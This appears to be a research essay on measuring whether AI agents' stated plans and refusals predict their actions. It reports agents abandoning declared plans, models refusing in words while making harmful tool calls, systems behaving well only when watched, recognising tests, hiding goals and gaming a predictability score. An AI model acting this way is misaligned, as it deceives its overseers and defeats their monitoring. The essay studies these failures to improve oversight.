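Software agents often write a plan before they start. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench). Each model then took one action at a time with its plan in view, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. S is the plan's ordered list of steps, and A is the record of actions. A program counted a plan as followed if all the steps the program could check occurred in the stated order, even if other actions came in between.

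According to the paper's summary, agents kept 22% to 45% of their plans on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench. The detailed results cover a wider range, with a low of 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench. On WebArena, the models kept 42% to 68% of their plans.

The models kept their longest plans least often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 kept 37% of its plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. Longer plans have more steps that can fail, and a constant 80% chance of keeping each step would give about 37% and 23%, so the drop need not mean that DeepSeek-V4 became less reliable as plans grew. The other two models did become less reliable. Gemma-4-26B kept 50% of its shorter plans but only 5% of its longer ones, where a constant chance per step would give about 36%. Qwen3.6-35B kept 36.5% of its shorter plans and 9.5% of its longer ones, where a constant chance would give 23%.

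A plan can help predict an agent's actions even when the agent doesn't follow all of it. Suppose a plan has ten yes-or-no steps and the agent, like Agent 1, keeps to each step 90% of the time, independently of the others. It follows the whole plan only 35% of the time, yet each step provides 0.531 bits, so the plan provides 5.31 of a possible 10 bits and U is 0.531. An all-or-nothing score therefore reveals very little about how well an overseer could predict the agent's next action from its plan. To measure this predictability, Oota and colleagues would need to code steps and actions into shared categories, or train a predictor on the text of the plans.

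The exact percentages are also uncertain. Oota and colleagues compared their program's judgments with those of two people on 100 ALFWorld records and found low agreement, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The two people agreed with each other about as little (0.35), so the main difficulty may be deciding what counts as keeping a plan when an agent takes a detour.

Models were more likely to complete their plans when they could revise them along the way. Oota and colleagues also built programs that made the agent work through its plan. One program fixed the whole plan at the start, and the models finished every step within the action limit on 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks. Another let the model revise the remaining steps after each observation, and all three models completed all of their planned steps. The revised plans were shorter, about four steps instead of six, which also made them easier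 to complete. But if an agent can rewrite its plan before every action, the plan gives an overseer little advance notice of what the agent will do.

Keeping to a plan is different from succeeding at the task. With enforced planning, DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%, but the program tried several plans and chose the most promising result, so much of the gain may come from the extra attempts. With three attempts, another kind of enforced planning succeeded on 96% of tasks.

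### Refusals that accompany a harmful act

Finding a better route can explain why a coding agent abandons its plan, but not why an agent carries out a request while refusing it in words. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as deleting evidence before a lawsuit or filtering job applicants by gender. Each model had 21 ordinary tools, including ones for sending messages and deleting files. The 108 requests came in five languages, with and without five kinds of social pressure, and under two system prompts, one of which told the model to refuse harmful requests.

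In 16,822 trials, a model used a tool that could change something and supplied real details. Another language model judged that in 8.57% of these trials, the model refused or objected in its text but still made the harmful tool call. In one, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed the company's records.

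The frequency is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand, and adjusting for the judge's errors on those cases raises the estimate to 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. The rate also varied by model, from zero for six models to 50% for Llama-4-Scout. It was undefined for another three, including GPT-5.4, which made no such calls. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for about two-fifths of the cases.

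The 8.57% figure is the share of these tool calls that came with a refusal or objection. An engineer deciding how far to trust a refusal needs to know the share of refusals that come with a harmful call. The judge did not classify the text in the roughly 177,500 of 194,368 completed trials that had no substantive tool call. If all of those contained a refusal, only 0.8% of refusals would have come with a harmful call, and U would be about 0.85. The true share is probably higher, because some models may have neither acted nor refused. Still, a gap of 8.57% is compatible with refusals that are very informative on average.

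A larger problem is that the judge read the model's final text together with all the tool calls from the session, so the objection may have come after the act. In that case, it would be a report of what the model had done, not a stated intention. To test stated intentions with these records, the researchers would need to separate the text that came before the first harmful call and classify it in every trial, including those in which the model never used a tool.

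### Specificity, timing and incentives

The results range from near-perfect agreement to none, but so do the conditions.

| Study | What the agent states | When | Pressure to deviate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* | One of four moves | Immediately before acting | None apparent | 0.7–1.8% mismatch |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, intentions for sycophancy and cards | Ratings about one task | Same session | None apparent | Correlations of .47 and .22 |
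| The same, in separate sessions | Ratings about one task | Another session | None apparent | Correlations of −.07 and .12 |
| Mannekote and colleagues, second experiment | An amount of money | One to six rounds ahead | None apparent | Error mostly grows with distance |
| Oota and colleagues | A list of steps | Before the task | Obstacles and better routes | 12–68% of plans kept |
| Bonás and colleagues | A refusal or objection | Before or after the act | A user asks for the harmful act | 8.57% of tool calls |

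Specific statements predict actions better than broad ones because they leave fewer actions open. "I am cautious" is compatible with almost any single move in a card game. But specific statements are also easier to break, as the long plans show. A more specific statement can have a lower match rate and still provide more bits of information about the action, so studies that report only match rates will tend to make vague promises look better.

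The time between a statement and an action matters for at least two reasons. The agent may learn something that gives it a reason to change its mind, and a language model may no longer have its statement in its context. The Trust Game forecasts suggest a third reason, that models may be poor at working out what they will do several steps later. The partner's behaviour was known in advance, but the models still predicted their own actions less well further ahead.

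An agent's incentives can strongly affect whether its stated intentions predict its actions. In a poker study, a player's labelled decision went to the software but did not appear in the other players' prompts, so a false one could not mislead them. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, where announcements were public and a false one could benefit the player who made it, models broke as many as 98.6% of their announcements, even though they acted soon after making them. People in surveys rarely have much to gain from a false answer, and when they don't do what they said they would, the reason is more likely to be forgetting, obstacles or a change of mind.

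This comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in models, tasks and measures. Only Kocielnik and colleagues varied both how specific the statement was and whether it was made in the same session as the action, and nobody in their tasks stood to gain from a false self-report. A better experiment would use one game and one set of models and change one condition at a time: whether the agent names an action or describes its general tendency, whether it acts immediately or ten steps later, and whether its partner hears the statement. With two possible actions, publishing a small table of counts for each condition would let anyone calculate U.

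## What a high or low score says about alignment

An agent whose statements remove all uncertainty about its actions may still be badly aligned, because the score covers only one link in a chain:

- W is what the people responsible for the agent want.
- G is the goal that the agent pursues.
- S is what the agent says it will do.
- A is what it does.

Suppose an engineer wants a software agent to clear out old files without losing anything that customers need. In training, the agent earned rewards for freeing disk space, and it now pursues that goal. It says "I will delete the customer archive" and then deletes it. The statement predicted the action perfectly, but the agent's goal (G) doesn't match what the engineer wants (W). U(A|S) doesn't detect this mismatch because it measures only the link between the agent's statements (S) and its actions (A).

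An agent's statement can also have no effect on its action. The planner that acted on a coin toss went straight from its plan to its action without using its announcement.

### Deception and goal drift

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, uses mutual information to distinguish goal drift, in which the agent's goal no longer matches what people want, from deceptive alignment, in which the agent hides its goal by behaving differently when someone is watching.

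Young gives the example of two gardening systems whose owners both want a natural-looking garden of native plants. Alpha has come to equate beauty with symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and enthusiastically explains why. Beta understands what its owner wants but aims to do less computing, and a plain field of grass requires the least. It plants native flowers and talks about sustainable ecosystems when the owner visits, then goes back to grass when the owner leaves.

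Let O be 1 when someone is observing or testing the agent, and 0 otherwise. In the letters used here (Young's differ), the two failures are:

Goal drift: I(W;G) ≪ H(W)

Deception: I(G;A|O=1) ≪ I(G;A|O=0)

The sign ≪ means "much less than". In goal drift, knowing the agent's goal tells an observer little about what people want. In deception, an observer can learn much less about the agent's goal from its actions when someone is watching, because agents with quite different goals all show the same good behaviour. Clearer instructions might help Alpha but not Beta, which already knows what its owner wants. Unannounced visits would work better for Beta.

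Both systems talk in the story, but the formulas have no variable for their statements. Adding one, S, makes the difference between the systems easier to test. Suppose each system announces what it will plant in each bed. Alpha's announcements would predict its planting whether or not the owner was there, while Beta's would predict it only during visits. An analyst could test for this difference by comparing H(A|S) in watched and unwatched periods, without knowing either system's goal. She would not discover Alpha's drift this way, because Alpha does what it says it will do.

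Mutual information can't distinguish a matching goal from a reversed one, just as it can't for statements. An agent that openly pursued the reverse of whatever its owner asked for would have I(W;G) = H(W), which is Young's condition for a goal that matches what people want. The formulas also make sense only for a collection of cases in which the goals vary, such as many owners with different tastes. Alpha has one owner and one goal, so H(W), H(G) and I(W;G) are all 0.

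A larger obstacle, which Young acknowledges, is that nobody can observe G directly. The paper proposes a first experiment but reports no results. A simple learning agent would collect items in a grid. One type would always earn a reward, and a second, more valuable type would earn one only when a signal showed that no evaluation was under way. The researcher would infer the agent's goal from the values it had learned. If the agent switched item types when the signal changed, the formulas should classify it as deceptive. But it could also be collecting whichever type earned the most reward at the time, without knowing that anyone was watching.

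### Goal-directedness without statements

Instead of trying to observe a goal, an analyst can suppose one and check how well it predicts what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build a measure on this idea, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps:

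1. The analyst chooses a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it would be.
2. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, she finds the most random behaviour that achieves it on average. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does.
3. She keeps whichever of these behaviours best predicts the agent's real actions.
4. The score is how far this prediction beats a uniform guess.

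For a single decision between k actions, the formula is:

MEG = max over β of Σ p(x,a) · log[ k · π_β(a|x) ]

π_β(a|x), the predicted probability of action a in context x, is proportional to exp(β · u), where u is the action's expected utility. All actions are equally likely when β is 0, and the probability concentrates on the action with the highest expected utility as β grows.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally often. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.278 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, or 1 bit. If an agent says "share" and "keep" equally often and does what it says 80% of the time, its statements also provide 0.278 bits about its actions, because the calculation is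 the same with the statement in place of the cheese's position.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, for the same reason that a consistent liar has a high U. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random behaviour would. They leave the sign out of their own version for simplicity.

In tests on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff, the score fell towards 0 as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal region grew, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score stayed high when it was computed by searching over many possible utility functions instead of using the true one, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore predicted its moves well.

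MEG works for agents that never say anything, but the analyst must be able to run other behaviours in the agent's environment, which is much harder in a company than in a grid world. She must also choose which outcomes the utility function covers. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on its own text. The score also describes only the situations in the data, so a goal that predicts well in tests may predict poorly elsewhere.

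Together, MEG and the measures of stated intention distinguish agents that either would confuse:

| Goal that predicts the actions | Statements predict the actions | Statements don't predict the actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people want | Helpful and open about its plans | Helpful, but often changes its plans |
| Something people would reject | Openly harmful | Harmful and misleading |
| None that the analyst tried | Carries out arbitrary announcements | Erratic |

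An agent in the bottom row may still have a goal that the analyst didn't think of.

### The case for relying on stated intentions

A high score can still be useful if it helps people control an agent whose goals they don't know. The best argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent's statements predict its actions.
2. An overseer can judge from a statement whether the act would be acceptable.
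3. The relation between statements and actions in tests also holds in real use.
4. Nothing severe hides among the actions that the statements fail to predict.

If all four are true, an overseer who reads each statement in time and has the power to intervene can stop bad acts before they happen. This conclusion is about oversight, not alignment, because it could hold even for an agent with terrible goals if the agent announced each harmful act and somebody stopped it.

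The first premise requires a low H(A|S), not a high U. An agent that says it will leave the database alone, and always does, satisfies the premise even though its U is undefined. The overseer must also understand the statements as the agent uses them, so the literal-reading loss should be low too.

Predictability scores can rank a less aligned agent above a more aligned one. Suppose an agent says "I will copy the customer records to an outside server" in half its episodes and "I will leave the records alone" in the other half, and always does what it said. Its U is 1, whereas the careful agent that postponed migrations when the backup had failed had a U of only 0.628. A low score means the overseer needs some other protection, such as tighter permissions, but it isn't evidence that the agent means harm.

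### Judging an act before it happens

An accurate statement helps only if the overseer can recognise a bad act from its description, and no measure of how well S predicts A tests that ability. Suppose a perfectly truthful agent, with a U of 1, announces 10,000 acts a day, of which 50 are harmful. An overseer who recognises 90% of the harmful acts and wrongly objects to 2% of the others will stop 45 harmful acts, miss five and raise 199 false alarms.

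Some harm also comes from combinations of acts. An agent might announce that it will export a customer table for a report, then that it will save the report in a shared folder, then that it will make the folder public so that a colleague can open it. Each act could pass inspection alone, but together they publish the customer data. The overseer needs the whole plan to catch this, but the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their plans.

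The premise is therefore most plausible for short tasks with a small set of familiar actions. It is harder to defend when an agent does specialised work that the overseer couldn't do herself.

### From tests to real use

An agent that recognises a test could keep its word during the test and break it elsewhere, as Beta did in the garden. There is good evidence that language models can recognise many tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

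Because these models were answering a direct question, Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how well models notice tests unprompted. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice, but they cite evidence that models mention being tested without being asked. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that year that such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

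Evidence that recognition changes behaviour is more mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests with different framings:

| Framing | Average compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Plain request | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Nayan and colleagues warn that test results make models look safer than they will be in use. These averages don't support that well, since models were slightly more careful when the prompt called the situation real than when it mentioned a grader. Telling a model that a situation is real is also a poor substitute for real use. But individual models did react strongly, and describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Nayan and colleagues also found that models that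 were better at recognising tests tended to be more affected by how a prompt framed the situation.

Other results suggest that recognizing a test often matters little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which saying that a situation was a test had limited effect on what models did. None of these experiments measured whether stated intentions predict actions less well outside tests.

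An agent that can recognise tests can have a much higher U in them than in real use. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and announces each half the time. It does what it announced in 99% of the episodes it recognises as tests and in 60% of all others. If it recognises every test, its U is 0.92 in tests and 0.03 in real use. If it recognises only three-quarters of the tests, its U in tests falls to 0.51, which should prompt an investigation. Imperfect recognition therefore gives an overseer some protection, although an agent that keeps its word whenever it is unsure would be harder to catch.

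The overseer can calculate the score after deployment as well as in tests, because statements and actions, unlike goals, leave records. Continued scoring would reveal a gap like the one above within a few dozen episodes, but that could be too late if the first broken statement did serious damage.

### One forbidden act in a thousand

Suppose an agent has eight routine acts, all equally likely, and announces each one truthfully. But one time in 1,000, it announces a routine act and then does a forbidden ninth act, such as deleting the customer database.

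After any statement, the agent does what it said with probability 0.999 and the forbidden act with probability 0.001. This leaves 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about its action. The entropy of its actions is 3.0084 bits, so U is 1 − 0.0114/3.0084 = 0.996.

The score is high because the forbidden act, although it carries 9.97 bits of surprise, happens so rarely that it adds only about 0.01 bits to the average. Its consequences don't enter the calculation at all:

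| Agent | U | Forbidden acts per 10,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always does what it says | 1 | 0 |
| Does the forbidden act once in 1,000 episodes | 0.996 | 10 |
| Does a different routine act once in 1,000 episodes | 0.995 | 0 |
| Does the forbidden act once in 20 episodes | 0.909 | 500 |

The agent that occasionally mixes up two harmless acts scores slightly lower than the agent that occasionally deletes the database, because the harmless mistakes are spread over seven acts and are harder to predict. Even an agent that deletes the database once in 20 episodes has a U above 0.9.

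One possible fix is to weight unannounced acts by severity, as weighted kappa does with disagreements. If the penalty is 1 for a routine mix-up and 10,000 for the forbidden act, the average penalty per episode is 0.001 for the harmless agent and 10 for the dangerous one. This puts them in the right order, but the result depends almost entirely on the 10,000, and two analysts could easily choose values that differ by a factor of ten. Weights also don't help if the forbidden act never appears in the tests. There is a 90% chance that the dangerous agent won't commit it in 100 episodes, and the agent will then have a perfect score under any weights.

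It is simpler to report forbidden acts separately, with the number of episodes. If none occurs in n independent episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The engineer would need about 3,000 clean episodes to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and about 3 million to rule out one in a million. Having no forbidden acts in 100 episodes is compatible with a rate of 3%, but most readers would not infer that from a U of 1.

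An average rate can also obscure a high rate of forbidden acts after one particular statement. Suppose all the forbidden acts follow "I will tidy the log files", which the agent says in an eighth of its episodes. The overall rate is still one in 1,000 and U is still about 0.997, but the rate after that statement is one in 125. A worst-case measure uses the highest rate of forbidden acts after any statement, so the overseer can see which statement to guard against, but it requires more data. If 3,000 clean episodes are divided evenly among eight statements, each statement has only 375 episodes, which is consistent with a rate as high as 0.8%.

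The same reasoning applies to contexts. If the agent deletes the database whenever a document contains a certain phrase, it may rarely do so in ordinary use, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can cause the deletion every time. Random sampling is likely to miss such triggers, so testers have to search for them deliberately.

Measurement alone can't rule out severe acts among those that the agent's stated intentions fail to predict, at least when they are very rare. An engineer can rely less on measurement by having software block every command that doesn't match what the agent said it would do. The agent then can't say "I will tidy the log files" and do something forbidden instead, because it would have to announce the forbidden act first. The engineer still has to judge the announcements correctly, and the software has to recognise a mismatch.

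### When the score becomes a training target

If developers reward an agent for a high score, the agent may find ways to raise it that don't help the overseer. An experiment from 2018 shows how readily training can change the information that an agent gives away. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice to maximise:

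expected reward + β · I(G;A|X)

G is the goal Alice must reach, A is her move and X is her position. She makes no statements, so an observer can learn her goal only from how she moves. A positive β rewards her for making the goal obvious, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it.

The first game took place on a five-by-five grid with the goal in the top left or top right corner. With a positive β, Alice moved towards the correct side from her first step. With a negative β, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning. Strouse and colleagues then added Bob, who had to find the same goal by watching her. He took about 30% longer when Alice had learned to hide it.

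In a second game, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She could take a key that opened one door, which revealed her destination, or make a detour for a master key that opened both. With a negative β, she chose the detour about half the time. Bob, who had a shorter route, almost always reached the door first or tied with her when she took the direct path, but did so much less than half the time when she took the detour.

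Reversing the sign of one number turned an agent that revealed its goal into one that concealed it. The agent, Alice, also changed what she did, not just how she signalled it, so a reward for predictable statements may change an agent's actions as well as its honesty. The change depends on which measure the developers use.

If training rewards a low H(A|S), the easiest way for an agent to score well is to do fewer kinds of things. An agent that always reads a file, whatever the task, has an H(A|S) of 0. Rewarding a high I(S;A) has the opposite effect, because an agent that truthfully announces every action scores highest when all actions are equally common. Suppose such an agent reads files in 85% of episodes and writes, sends and deletes in 5% each. Its I(S;A) is about 0.85 bits. If it did each of the four a quarter of the time, its I(S;A) would be 2 bits. The reward would more than double,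 and the agent would delete files five times as often as its work required.

An agent rewarded for high I(S;A) could also use a private code instead of ordinary English, because I(S;A) stays the same when the agent swaps the meanings of its statements. Strouse and colleagues note a similar limit in their method. Mutual information sets an upper bound on what Bob can infer from Alice's moves, but he may be unable to decode everything they contain. Anwar and colleagues saw something like this in their side experiment, where the run with the highest estimated information had reasoning that the monitor could hardly understand. Developers could discourage private codes by instead rewarding a low literal-reading loss, with meanings that people fixed beforehand, but an agent could still lower its loss by avoiding hard tasks.

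An agent can also raise its score by truthfully announcing many unimportant acts. Suppose one act in ten matters, such as sending or withholding a payment, and the agent's statements about payments are unrelated to what it does. On those acts alone, U is 0. In the other nine acts, the agent opens one of eight folders at random and announces each choice truthfully. If the analyst pools everything, the entropy of the actions is 3.27 bits and the statements leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, so U is 0.97, even though the payments are no more predictable than before. To prevent this, the analyst has to list the acts that matter in advance and score them separately.

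Such problems are a good reason to keep at least one version of the score out of training. Even then, developers who repeatedly keep only the models that score well are selecting for the score, although more weakly than if they rewarded it directly.

### One diagnostic among several

Defenders of the measure can accept most of these objections and reply that U was never supposed to certify an agent, just as a normal blood pressure reading doesn't certify that a patient is healthy. U is easy to calculate from ordinary records without access to the agent's goals, and a change in the score can be informative even if the score itself isn't. If a new version of an agent drops from 0.9 to 0.6 on the same tasks, the engineer should investigate what changed, whether or not 0.9 was good enough.

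This reply is convincing as long as the other diagnostics exist and don't share the same weakness. Counts of forbidden acts cover the rare cases that U misses, and MEG can test for goals that the agent never mentions. But an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass all three in the laboratory. Several measures therefore protect best when at least one of them comes from real use.

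The case for measuring unpredictability in its own right doesn't depend on catching deceptive agents. An agent with a perfectly good goal can do damage by acting erratically, and there is some evidence that language models often fail in this way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

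Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. Suppose two models each get 20% of answers wrong. The first always fails on the same fifth of the questions, so its errors are all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 20% chance of failing on every question. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its average score is 0.8, its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8.

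The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent but about as accurate. Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were equally or somewhat less coherent. Hägele and colleagues take these results as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

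Critics soon pointed out that this conclusion goes beyond the data. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper measures incoherence as a share of a model's error, regardless of how large that error is, so a model that almost never fails could count as highly incoherent. A member of the paper's team agreed in a comment that "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. RobertM also argued that the paper excludes deceptive schemers by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a schemer would consistently achieve an outcome that people don't want, which counts as bias. The definition therefore covers schemers, but tests with known correct answers may not give a schemer any reason to reveal itself.

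*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link with reasoning length. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question rather than the model. The experiments also date from the summer of 2025, so the results may not describe current models.

Despite these reservations, the distinction between repeated and changing errors helps in interpreting stated intentions. If an agent makes the same choice every time it faces a task, an observer who has seen it do the task often enough can predict that choice without a statement. When the choice varies from run to run, knowing the context leaves some uncertainty, which a statement from the same run may remove. H(A|X) measures how uncertain the agent's action is to someone who knows the task, and H(A|S,X)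 measures how much of that uncertainty remains after the agent has said what it will do. Hägele and colleagues didn't ask models to announce their choices, so their results can't show how much statements would reduce the uncertainty.

Averaging several answers reduces variance, roughly in proportion to the number of answers. This rarely works for actions, because many of them, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and repeated. Statements are easier to repeat, so before letting an agent act, an engineer could restart it ten times from the same point, ask for its plan each time, and hold off if the plans disagree. Agreement would be evidence against an erratic choice, but an agent with a consistently harmful goal could give the same plan every time.
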